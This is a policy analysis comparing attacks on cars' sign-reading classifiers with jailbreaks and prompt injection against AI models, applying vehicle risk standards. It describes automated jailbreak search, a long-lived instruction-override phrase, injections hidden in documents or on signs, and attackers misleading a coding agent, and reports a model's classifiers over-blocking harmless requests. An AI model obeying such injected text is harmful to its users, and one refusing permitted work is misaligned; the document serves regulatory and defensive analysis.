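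Researchers may use full access to a classifier because it is convenient, so its use in an experiment does not prove that an attacker would need it. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) describes an attacker who sends false data over a car's internal network to push it out of its lane. A version of the attack that relied on the manufacturer's design data was rated low for feasibility. The new version learned from recordings of normal driving instead, and it moved a simulated car 1.25 metres sideways, more than the 0.9 metres needed to leave the lane. It scored 13 fewer points for the effort required, which raised its feasibility rating to high. A sticker attack works differently, but a low rating that depends on secrecy is equally fragile. Breier and Hou would treat all knowledge as public unless there is evidence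 that the attacker needs controlled information and could not recover it from a spare part.

An attacker can have good reason to put a sticker on a stop sign rather than remove it. By Breier and Hou's test, one attack dominates another if it can cause all the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. Removing a sign is certainly no harder than designing a sticker, but the damage is different. Human drivers miss a removed sign too, so somebody will probably report it, while a sticker can stay up for weeks because people still see a stop sign. If the sticker makes a car read "speed limit 80", the car may also speed up, which a missing sign would not cause. Removal dominates only when the attacker just wants some car, no matter which, to drive through the junction once.

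### Rating a jailbreak of the hypothetical model

The criminal in the second running example wants a universal jailbreak that makes the model help with break-ins. The table compares this jailbreak with the sticker, again using invented levels and assuming that the developer's safeguards would delay an expert for several months.

| Factor | Designing the sticker | Copying the sticker | Finding the jailbreak | Copying the jailbreak |
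|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | Low | High |

The person who finds the jailbreak scores zero on three of the five factors. Anyone can open the chat page at any hour, an ordinary laptop is enough, and the attacker can learn about the safeguards from the model's refusals. The developer's work therefore affects the score only through the elapsed time and expertise the attacker needs.

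If the developer offered the model's hacking abilities only to vetted organisations, the window of opportunity might be rated "difficult", which would add 10 points. But the criminal could steal a vetted customer's password, which might be much easier than finding a jailbreak. When several routes lead to the same harm, the standard's example uses the rating of the easiest one.

Analysts do not agree on how to score remote access. Dantas and colleagues call the window unlimited for a car's mobile connection, while Kühr and colleagues give remote attacks the full 10 points. Giving the full 10 points makes some sense for a camera, since a remote attacker usually has to break into another part of the car to reach the images, but would be wrong for a public chat page. The simplest method in the standard's annex uses only the attacker's location, rating every network attack as high and every attack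 that needs physical access as very low. A jailbreak that took experts a year would therefore get the top rating, and a sticker that a child could copy would get the bottom one if the analyst counted it as physical.

The points also don't reflect how easily an attacker can retry. Elapsed time is measured in days, but the chance of finding a jailbreak depends on the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and that attempts are independent. Someone who tests 20 stickers at the roadside has a 0.2% chance of finding one that works, while a program that sends the model 50,000 different prompts over a weekend has a more than 99% chance of finding a jailbreak.

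*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which one language model generated attack prompts for another, and sometimes a smaller model was enough. It also points to bloggers who maintain lists of working jailbreaks. One phrase that told a model to ignore its earlier instructions kept working on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. The paper argues that attackers will keep winning as long as attacks take far fewer resources to develop than defences. Its evidence ends in 2024, and developers have since added more layers of protection around their strongest models, so the examples are weak evidence of how long a jailbreak would take today. The difference in resources is still a good reason for a requirement to specify how many attempts the attacker gets.

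Monitoring is the developer's main way to make attempts harder. If it banned each account after 50 suspicious prompts, the weekend's 50,000 prompts would take 1,000 accounts. The attack-potential method does not include this effect. When ud din and Ahmed compared several attacks on a car's internal network, they noticed the same gap. Conventional attacks set off alarms between 66% and 100% of the time. Their own attack set off each of the seven monitors they tried at most 2.4% of the time. The standard calculation still gave their attack and four of the conventional ones the same maximum risk value. They propose adding detection to the formula.

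A single total cannot represent all this. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) tried to measure the security of machine learning in autonomous vehicles but could not reduce the attacker's effort to one number. They ended up with four values that an analyst has to interpret individually. A regulator can still use the five factors as a checklist for describing an attacker, without adding up the points.

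### Presence, reach and the power to respond

An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign to fool a car has to travel to the sign for each trial, wait for the right kind of car and watch what it does. If the car stops, the sticker may have failed, or the driver may have braked. Someone trying to jailbreak a model pays at most a few cents per attempt and reads the result within seconds.

The need to be physically present also limits how much one successful attack can affect. A sticker affects only the cars that pass one junction and have a classifier it can fool. Somebody has to go to a second junction to affect it too. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, people anywhere can use it, and it may also work on other companies' models. Williams-King and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded across a wide range of model designs.

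The attackers' motives differ just as much. An attacker who causes a crash at a junction gains little apart from the harm itself, whereas a criminal who gets hacking help from an AI model can steal money or data. Many people also look for jailbreaks out of curiosity or to build a reputation, and criminals can use what they publish.

People who attack vehicles in the street risk being seen. In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man after a bystander filmed an attack on a driverless taxi (MyNewsLA, *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*, 2026). A person who misuses a model may be in another country and using a stolen account.

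The developer of a hosted model has much more power to respond to an attacker than a car manufacturer does. It can read what the attacker types, close the account and change the safeguards for every user at once. The manufacturer of a family car doesn't learn that someone has altered a sign unless a driver or the car reports it, and it cannot ban anybody from the street. Robotaxi companies fall in between. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, suspended an account after teenagers hung out of the windows of a moving car (Pearl, 2026, *LA's Waymo Stunt-Riding Teens Get Account Suspended*). It could do this because they were customers, but it has no account to suspend when the attacker is a passer-by.

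The developer has another advantage over the car manufacturer because it hosts its model. Anyone can buy the family car, remove the camera and test stickers on it in a garage, unobserved and for as long as they like. For this reason, Breier and Hou assign an unlimited window to an analyst with a spare part. The hypothetical model stays on its developer's servers, so attackers have to practise where the developer can watch them or use a different model, from which the results may not transfer.

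If a developer publishes the weights, this advantage disappears. Attackers can run the model on their own computers, where nobody monitors them or limits their attempts. They can also train it further to remove its refusals and leave out the developer's separate classifiers. The developer cannot recall a published version either. A requirement for an open-weight model therefore cannot assume the same attacker as one for a hosted model, because three of the four safeguards do not apply.

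If criminals can download an open model that is just as good at hacking and has no working safeguards, jailbreaking the hosted model gives them nothing new. If the open model is weaker, the jailbreak still lets them do more damage. A developer that argues a jailbreak adds no risk because of an open model should therefore have to show that the open model is as capable at the task in question.

### When the user is the victim

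When a prompt injection is hidden in a document such as the supplier's report, the bank employee who asked the AI assistant for a summary is like a passenger whose car has misread a sign. Passengers in driverless taxis can be similarly powerless when the attacker is standing outside. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger who was helpless and in serious danger while someone vandalised the car.

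Defences that work against jailbreaks can fail here. A developer that bans the account that carried out the harmful instruction punishes the bank. Vetting customers does not help, because the employee is an honest customer and the attacker may have no account.

The attacker also gets less feedback than a jailbreaker. The person who planted the instruction usually can't see the assistant's reply, and may learn that the attack worked only when stolen data arrives. But if the assistant is sold to the public, the attacker can buy access and practise on a copy, much as the sticker's designer could practise on a camera unit.

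Prompt injection can also work through physical objects, as sticker attacks do, when a vehicle uses a vision-language model. These models take in both images and text, and some experimental driving systems use them to interpret the road scene and choose what to do. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University showed in simulations and on a small robotic vehicle that text on a sign could change the decisions of vehicles and drones controlled by such models. The attacker has to be present, as with a sticker, but exploits the same weakness that lets a web page mislead an assistant.

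The family car is not open to this attack, because its classifier can only choose from a fixed list of signs and cannot act on a sentence. The rating would change considerably for a vehicle that is vulnerable. An attacker who can write the pattern in ordinary words may not need an expert or months of work, so even the first attack could have high feasibility. People nearby could also read the sign, so it is easier to notice than a carefully designed sticker. Manufacturers that replace a classifier with a vision-language model should therefore rate their sign attacks again, even if the new model reads ordinary signs better.

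### What attackers have done so far

Real attacks on automated vehicles have been much cruder than those in the research papers. In San Francisco in 2023, activists stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2025, about 50 people in the same city ordered Waymo taxis to one dead-end street as a prank. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that people have also set fire to Waymo's cars, slashed their tyres and covered them in graffiti.

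Tangermann writes mainly about a man in Denver who pulls up in front of Waymo's taxis, traps them with traffic cones and throws eggs at them. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the police know of about 30 incidents since the service started in September 2026. The man's car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo, but nobody has established his motive. Waymo puts its costs at about $2,000. The district attorney's office is still collecting evidence but has not brought charges, because it believes there was no damage and therefore no crime. Being visible in the street makes an attacker easier to identify, but it may not deter attacks much if the authorities are unsure which law applies.

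The taxi recognises the cones correctly and stops because its designers want it to keep out of coned-off areas. On the points table this attack scores about 1, like the copied sticker, and it needs no design work beforehand. Someone who only wants to stop a driverless taxi therefore has no reason to develop an adversarial pattern, though someone who wants to make a car drive through a junction still might.

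No public report appears to describe a crash that investigators traced to a crafted adversarial pattern, which is some evidence that such attacks are rare. Waymo's cars alone have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, by Stumpf's count. But they carry laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, so their record is weaker evidence about a car that relies on one camera to read signs. An investigator might also miss the cause, since a sticker can fall off or look like ordinary damage in the camera's recording.

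The record for general-purpose models is more serious. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations. That November, it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The group had misled the model by posing as a security company's staff. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work. It banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

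The November case closely resembles the second running example, in which the hypothetical model's honest customers include the bank's security staff. The November attackers pretended to be people like them. The case also shows why the expertise factor is hard to apply. A conventional rating might give a bank 6 points because breaking in takes an expert. If the model can supply most of that expertise, the limiting factor becomes the skill needed to get past the model's safeguards.

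The two records are not directly comparable. Vehicle attacks happen in public, where bystanders film them. Misuse of a hosted model comes to light mainly when the developer detects and publishes it, and misuse of an open model may leave no record with any developer. The record therefore probably undercounts misuse of models more than attacks on cars. Even so, the evidence supports different priorities, because a car regulator has to plan for sophisticated attacks that may never have caused a crash, while an AI regulator is dealing with attackers who are already active.

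### Writing the attacker into a requirement

A requirement should describe what the attacker has and can do in enough detail that two testers would imagine the same person. "A sophisticated attacker" is too vague. The examples below use invented figures.

One attacker of the family car has bought a car of the same type and studied it for six months. They can attach printed material to any public sign but cannot touch the victim's car or its network. A second attacker has no expertise and copies a published sticker design. The manufacturer needs to consider both, because it might rely on the difficulty of designing a sticker to stop the first attacker but not the second.

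For the hypothetical model, the attacker is a small team of experts with three months, 1,000 accounts and a program that generates prompts. They know everything the developer has published about its safeguards but do not have the weights. The developer may ban accounts during the three months, as it would in normal operation. The requirement should also cover a layman who copies a jailbreak from the internet and a criminal who has taken over a vetted customer's account.

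A prompt injection attacker needs a separate description. The attacker can write one document that the bank's assistant will read, and can practise on their own copy of the assistant. They cannot see the bank's screens or type into its account.

The developer will often want to argue that some of these attackers would fail or give up. Breier and Hou's rule for car hardware is that an analyst gives no credit for resistance without evidence, and for the most consequential attacks only test results count. Under the same rule, a developer could not claim that a jailbreak takes an expert six months just because its model has many layers of safeguards. The developer would need results from experts who had seriously tried to find one. Until then, the regulator would assume that finding a jailbreak is as easy as copying one.

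## Weighing the stakes and the cost of caution

A risk rating combines the effort an attack takes with the harm it would do. Defences can also do harm. A car that brakes in every uncertain situation endangers the driver behind it. Similarly, a model that refuses every ambiguous request fails the security staff it is supposed to help.

### How vehicle standards grade harm

Car manufacturers sort injuries into four classes, which come from the functional safety standard, ISO 26262. The cyber security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, has its own labels for them. Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues, in *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats* (2026), match the two scales as follows:

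| ISO 26262 class | Injuries | ISO/SAE 21434 rating |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | Negligible |
| S1 | Light or moderate | Moderate |
| S2 | Severe or life-threatening, but survival is probable | Major |
| S3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal | Severe |

ISO 26262 combines the injury class with ratings for exposure (E0 to E4), which are higher for more common situations, and controllability (C0 to C3), which are higher for harms that are harder to avoid. Together, the three ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, which sets how strict the engineering has to be. The mildest combinations need only ordinary quality management. In a report on steering systems with no mechanical link to the wheels, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, considers a car that swerves by itself at high speed on a country road. The hazard gets level D because a head-on collision could kill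 (S3), people often drive on such roads (E4), and the driver could hardly prevent the crash (C3).

Suppose engineers rate a missed stop sign in the family car S3, E3 and C2, choosing C2 because a driver watching the road can normally brake in time. The grid gives level B. If the car had no driver, controllability would become C3 and the level would rise to C. The exposure rating makes less sense for an attack, because the attacker can choose the junction.

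Injury is only one of four kinds of impact in ISO/SAE 21434, along with financial loss, operational impact (loss of vehicle functions) and loss of privacy. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* explains that all four describe consequences for road users, although a manufacturer may add categories if it can justify them. The paper also applies an older method, from a research project called EVITA, to an attack that sends cars false speed limits. On EVITA's scale from 0 to 4, the attack scores 2 for safety because confused drivers in several cars might have minor accidents, 2 for finances because of speeding fines, and 0 for privacy. It scores 4 for operational impact because drivers would lose confidence in the system.

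A requirement for AI models could use the four categories, but it would have to specify whose losses count, since a bank's customers are not road users. It would also need a longer scale. A crash that will probably kill one person already gets the top rating, so an attack that might kill a hundred could not be rated any higher.

### What counts as harm in the EU code

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

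- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

These are kinds of event, and the code has no common scale for how bad each would be. Developers estimate probability and severity themselves, in any format from a range of percentages and euros to a single word such as "moderate". They then decide what is acceptable mainly by setting tiers of model capability, for example how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out by itself.

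*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains why vehicle engineers find this unfamiliar. Traditional safety engineering starts from a product in a particular setting. A humanoid robot, for example, poses different dangers in a care home than in a factory, so it needs different controls. Developers of frontier models, by contrast, assess a model's abilities before anyone knows where people will use it. In safety engineering terms, a model's skill at hacking is not yet a hazard, because the same skill can help a bank's staff as well as a criminal.

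### One crash or mass harm

People often say that a fooled car causes one crash, while a jailbroken model could contribute to mass harm. A sticker at one junction can't spread the way a cyberattack can, and the code's definition of cyber risk supports the concern about models. It covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the impact they can achieve, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities and scaling up attacks.

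The contrast is weaker for attacks on cars in general. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep's brakes and accelerator over the mobile network, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Jayaratne and colleagues use this case to criticise how manufacturers apply ISO/SAE 21434, usually considering only the individual vehicle. They simulated an attacker who remotely immobilises cars on a four-lane stretch of the M25, the motorway around London, during the afternoon peak. One stopped car reduced average speed over the next hour by 3%, two by 33% and three by 56%. Rating each car separately would miss most of that effect.

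Family cars of the same type share a classifier, so one sticker design may fool the whole fleet, although each sticker causes only local harm. The harm is no longer local if the cars accept sign or speed-limit data over a network.

Most jailbreaks also do far less than the contrast suggests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a jailbreak that Amazon researchers found in Claude Fable 5, which had been released to the public in June 2026. The discovery led to the model's temporary suspension. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

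Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and one harmless jailbreak is little evidence that the next will be harmless. The company reported at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It is therefore better to compare the worst cases. The worst jailbreak could do much more harm than the worst sticker attack, even though the typical jailbreak may do less harm than the typical car crash.

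### Two baselines

New UN rules on automated driving require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). An earlier draft, quoted by Connected Automated Driving, set the standard at a "competent and careful human driver" and also required freedom from unreasonable safety risk. The rules apply to systems that do all the driving, but the comparison with a human driver is useful for the family car too. A careful driver would stop at a stop sign with a small sticker on it, so the car should as well, but nobody could expect either to stop if the sign had been stolen.

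The baseline still needs interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) is a British proposal to have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver standard, taking account of national differences. It allows several approaches, including comparing the system with a reference driver and assessing the system's behaviour.

Comparing automated cars with human drivers across all driving together can hide a weakness to attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful humans have ten crashes per 100 million kilometres, and an automated car has five, plus one caused by altered signs. The car is safer overall, but it misreads signs that any careful human would read correctly. A regulator who looked only at the total would approve the car, and attackers could then exploit the weakness more often. A robustness requirement should therefore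 compare the car with a careful human driver in each situation separately.

Because a general-purpose model has no human counterpart comparable to a car's driver, the usual comparison is with what an attacker could do without the model. The capability the model adds is often called uplift. Developers can estimate it by giving similar people the same task with and without the model, though for serious crimes they have to use harmless substitutes for the task.

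The answer depends on what "without the model" means. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a criminal needs six months to break into a bank unaided, two months with an open model anyone can download, and one week with a jailbroken version of the hypothetical model. The jailbreak saves almost six months compared with working unaided, but less than two compared with using the open model. An expert who could have broken in within ten days gains very little by either comparison.

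Definitions differ too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines significant uplift as capabilities that a malicious actor could not find anywhere else. The EU code's broader wording covers lowering the barriers to an attack, which a model can do just by organising knowledge that a beginner would otherwise spend a year collecting. For the same model, a developer could truthfully report no significant uplift under the first definition and a serious risk under the second.

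A baseline of existing models also rises over time. If each new model adds 5% to what attackers could do with the best one before it, every developer can describe its own contribution as small, but after ten releases attackers can do 63% more. A requirement should compare new models with those available on a stated date, or include a comparison with no AI.

### Why the tolerated risk is harder to state for a model

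A regulator that uses human drivers as a baseline can state the tolerated risk as a rate, such as crashes per kilometre, and check it against traffic statistics. People already accept that careful drivers sometimes crash. But there is no accepted number of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power grids, and no statistic for how many would have happened without AI.

McDermid and colleagues found this difficulty in an early version of Google DeepMind's safety framework. At one level of risk, the framework called for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that the number of incidents would stay below a set limit. They point out that for harms this severe, any number above zero seems highly undesirable. They propose counting an incident each time a safeguard is triggered, rather than each time someone is harmed. A developer can then set a limit above zero, because several safeguards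 have to fail before an attack succeeds.

Layering safeguards works only if they fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous request in 100. If their failures are unrelated, one request in a million gets past all three. If the same odd phrasing gets past every safeguard, one in 100 does. Safety engineers call this a common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues suggest looking for it in AI safeguards. Such a failure is a real possibility when a refusal-trained model and its classifiers have learned from similar data.

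### False braking and blocked requests

Caution in a car can also cause crashes. In another simulation by Jayaratne and colleagues, an attacker makes one car brake hard on a busy motorway, and six cars behind it crash. They rated the outcome severe for two of the seven vehicles, major for four and moderate for one. These ratings are probably too high. The results list a 92 km/h change in speed for both cars in the first collision, but the paper's own formula gives 46 km/h each for two equally heavy cars, which would make both ratings moderate. The chain of collisions is still plausible, and a car braking for a false obstacle could start one as easily as a hacker could.

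Regulators limit excessive caution in automated cars. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises draft guidance on a UN provision against unreasonable disruption to traffic. Under the draft, a car can still make others adjust their speed in normal ways, such as when it joins a motorway or slows for a traffic light. By implication, a car that kept stopping for no reason could break the rule even if it never hit anything.

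Among AI models, Fable 5 is the best-documented example of deliberate over-caution. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Fable without its safeguards would be as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April not to release to the general public. Anthropic therefore set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and the margin was much larger than for any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the classifiers may only unlock something harmless.

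Users paid for this in several ways:

- Anthropic's head of product management acknowledged at the launch that the safeguards would block some benign requests at first (Fortune (2026) interviewed her). The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* gives the company's average for how often they triggered, and adds that some users had a harmless request blocked in their very first message.
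- After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.
- Biologists fared worst. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

A blocked request usually goes to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. This is less disruptive than a refusal, much as slowing down is less disruptive than an emergency stop. Anthropic argued that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the biology safeguards. In August 2026, it retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules, which cut switches to the weaker model by about 85%, but Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. On its support page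 for the newer Fable 5.2, Anthropic still promises fewer false positives.

Moving a classifier's threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic says its August version still generally blocks harmful requests. Car manufacturers can similarly choose between making the braking threshold more sensitive and adding a second sensor.

An attacker can also exploit caution. They could design a sticker that triggers a car's brakes, or hide alarming phrases in a supplier's report so that the classifiers block the bank's assistant whenever it reads the file. A blocked request can itself be a security problem for the bank if it leaves a flaw unrepaired.

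The EU code mentions the downsides of caution only in its introductory recitals, which encourage methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value for medicine. A binding requirement should set a limit on blocked harmless requests, as the UN rules do for disruption to traffic, because a model that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test.

### An expected-harm calculation

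Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model is choosing between a wide safety margin and a narrow one. All the numbers here are invented. The wide margin blocks an extra million harmless requests a year, and each costs a user €5 worth of time, so the total cost is €5 million a year. The narrow margin avoids that cost but adds a small probability, *p*, that a jailbreak will lead to a €10 billion attack on the banking system in a given year. The wide margin is worth its cost if

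*p* × €10 billion > €5 million

which means that *p* must be more than 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

To estimate *p*, the developer multiplies four probabilities:

1. Someone finds a universal jailbreak that the wide margin would have stopped (20%).
2. Someone uses it to attempt an attack on this scale (5%).
3. The attack succeeds (10%).
4. It would have failed without the model (50%).

The product is exactly 0.0005, so the two margins come out equal. Small changes to the estimates settle the matter one way or the other:

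| Estimates | *p* | Expected harm per year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four half as high | 1 in 32,000 | €0.3 million | Narrow margin |
| As listed | 1 in 2,000 | €5 million | Equal |
| All four twice as high | 1 in 125 | €80 million | Wide margin |

Skilled testers can improve the first estimate, and experiments with and without the model can improve the fourth. The second and third depend on what criminals decide to do and how well banks defend themselves, which nobody can measure well. Learning from experience would also take too long, because it would take about 6,000 years without such an attack to be 95% confident that *p* is no more than 1 in 2,000.

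The small harms are much easier to count. If 100,000 family cars each drive 10,000 kilometres a year and brake needlessly once every 100,000 kilometres, the manufacturer will have 10,000 cases to study after one year. An AI developer can sample blocked requests every day, and its customers will complain about them. Both companies will therefore have far better evidence for relaxing their safeguards than for keeping them strict.

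The calculation also leaves out the rare, large harm that the wide margin would cause if it stopped the bank's staff from finding a flaw that a criminal later used. In favor of caution, a simple average ignores speed and irreversibility, which the EU code lists among the features that make a risk systemic. Many people would pay more than €5 million a year to avoid a 1 in 2,000 chance of a banking collapse.

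A regulator cannot supply the missing probability, but it can require the developer to publish its calculation, including the value of *p* at which it would choose the other margin. A regulator that thinks the real risk is higher than 1 in 2,000 can then challenge the estimates behind that figure, which it could not do if the developer reported only that the risk is "moderate".

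## Bounding the claim when there is no operational design domain

A manufacturer's estimate of how often its car will misread a sign holds only for the roads and weather the manufacturer considered. Vehicle engineers write these conditions down as an operational design domain, or ODD, and then have to show only that the car is safe within them. A general-purpose model has no such list because people can ask it for anything. A requirement for the model therefore needs limits defined some other way, and those limits are not much use unless the developer can tell when someone has crossed them.

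### What an operational design domain contains

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats the J3016 definition of an ODD as the set of operating conditions for which a driving system or feature is specifically designed. An ODD can restrict the surroundings, region and time of day, and require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent.

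ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), published as ISO 34503, gives the list a standard structure with three headings:

- scenery, meaning things that stay in place, such as roads, junctions and signs
- environmental conditions, such as rain, dust, light and data connections
- dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself

The limits have to be objective. If a car can cope only with light rain, its ODD should give a figure, such as less than 2.5 mm an hour, because an ODD that lists only "rainfall" includes every kind of rain. One condition can also limit another, as in an ISO example where a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. The manufacturer can also specify the type, language and quality of signs, and whether they are permanent or temporary.

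Even a careful list will have gaps. ISO warns that no practical ODD covers everything a vehicle may encounter where people use it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, say that defining an ODD for complex systems in the real world is extremely challenging.

An automated car therefore has to detect when it is about to leave its ODD. It compares the conditions around it with the listed ones as it drives, and ISO requires manufacturers to define the conditions so that this is possible. As a limit approaches, the car can prompt a person to take over, bring itself to a safe stop, or continue with reduced performance. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the joint ISO and SAE edition of J3016, explains who has to act. At Level 3, the system prompts the user to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At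 Level 4, it has to reach a stable stop without help, for example by parking on the shoulder.

The family car in the first running example is less automated than this. Its sign display falls outside J3016 because it only informs the driver. Its automatic speed control is Level 1, or Level 2 if the car also steers. ISO 34503 is mainly for Levels 3 and 4. The manufacturer could still borrow its format, but it would be up to the driver to notice that conditions had changed.

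An ODD limits what the manufacturer must prove. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* lists three things to demonstrate: that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. If the evidence falls short, the manufacturer may have to restrict the conditions further. For example, a manufacturer that cannot show its car reads signs in heavy rain can exclude heavy rain, but must then show that the car recognises it and responds safely.

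### An attacker can stay inside the domain

Suppose somebody puts a sticker on a permanent stop sign in a town, and a family car approaches at 50 km/h on a dry afternoon. The road, sign type, weather, light and speed are all within the operational design domain. The attacker's intention is not a condition a sensor could measure, so nothing triggers the car to hand over control.

A regulator should reject any exclusion based on a condition that neither the car nor its driver can detect. For example, a manufacturer could formally exclude the attack by writing "unaltered signs only" under sign quality. The car would then have to detect altered signs, and a manufacturer whose car could do that reliably would already have solved most of the problem. The driver is unlikely to help, because the altered sign still looks like a stop sign to a person.

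Attackers can also exploit the boundary. If a driverless taxi stops whenever conditions fall outside its ODD, someone who can fake those conditions can stop it at will, much as people already stop these taxis with traffic cones.

An ODD is still useful against attackers because it specifies which signs, speeds and lighting to test. ISO lets testers include undesired behaviour by other road users in a test scenario, and an altered sign would be a natural addition. The manufacturer can also make attacks harder by restricting a function. For example, the family car might raise its speed automatically only where its map has a speed limit to compare with the sign. The car can check whether the map has a limit, and an attacker cannot change that by putting a sticker on the sign.

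### Why a general-purpose model has no domain

ISO describes the ODD of a Level 5 car as unlimited, but such a car would still only drive, whereas a general-purpose model accepts any text, in any language, about any subject. No measurement of a prompt can define the model's operating conditions the way millimetres of rain help define a car's.

Other people also decide what the model is for. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains that conventional risk management standards assume a specific intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. General-purpose models have no intended use, or only a very general one. If a system gives medical advice on a few conditions, an evaluator can test it for that purpose, but it would have to meet different requirements if a company used it to run job interviews.

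Car suppliers have a milder version of this problem. ISO 26262 lets them analyse a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat electric motor that one of them had advised on. A manufacturer might put one motor at each wheel, use one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing a single design. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model because its customers can invent far more uses than a motor has arrangements.

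Customers also connect new tools to a model after its release, and it is hard to predict how much a tool will add to what the model can do. When Anthropic let two models keep notes in files while playing a card game, Claude Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as that of the older Opus 4.8. If a customer connects the hypothetical model to a network scanner, a jailbreak that used to produce only advice might produce a list of vulnerable computers, even though the model has not changed.

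### Whether safety can belong to a model

In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm lies in the linked page or attached file, which the model never sees. A model therefore can't be made to refuse phishing emails without making it refuse to write emails altogether.

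This argument would apply even to a model whose safeguards always worked as designed, so it does not depend on jailbreaks, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider potentially fixable. Suppose 1,000 people give such a model the same server program and ask whether it has any security flaws, and five of them (an invented figure) are criminals. If the safeguards use only the request, the model must either refuse 995 honest people or help five criminals. Better training cannot separate the two groups, because nothing in the text distinguishes them.

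Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses stop phishing emails no matter who or what wrote them. The developer of a hosted model can also review whole accounts, which is easier than judging single requests because an account may contain hundreds of requests and a later attack can reveal their purpose.

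Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. The original essay partly allows for this, accepting that AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, and that its argument is weaker for adversarial inputs such as prompt injection.

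The case of the 1,000 identical requests also depends on honest people having a reason to make the request. Hardly any of them need a program that encrypts a hospital's files for ransom, so a model that always refuses to write one is hardly less useful. Defences outside the model have limits too. A scanner may catch a phishing email, but a bank cannot fix a software flaw that only the attacker knows about.

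This second problem has grown since the essay appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an analysis that found little added risk from open models automating the search for software flaws. By June 2026, Anthropic was describing its Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting such flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that developers can limit dangerous abilities through the training data, the model's weights or the deployed system, but that none of the three is sufficient alone.

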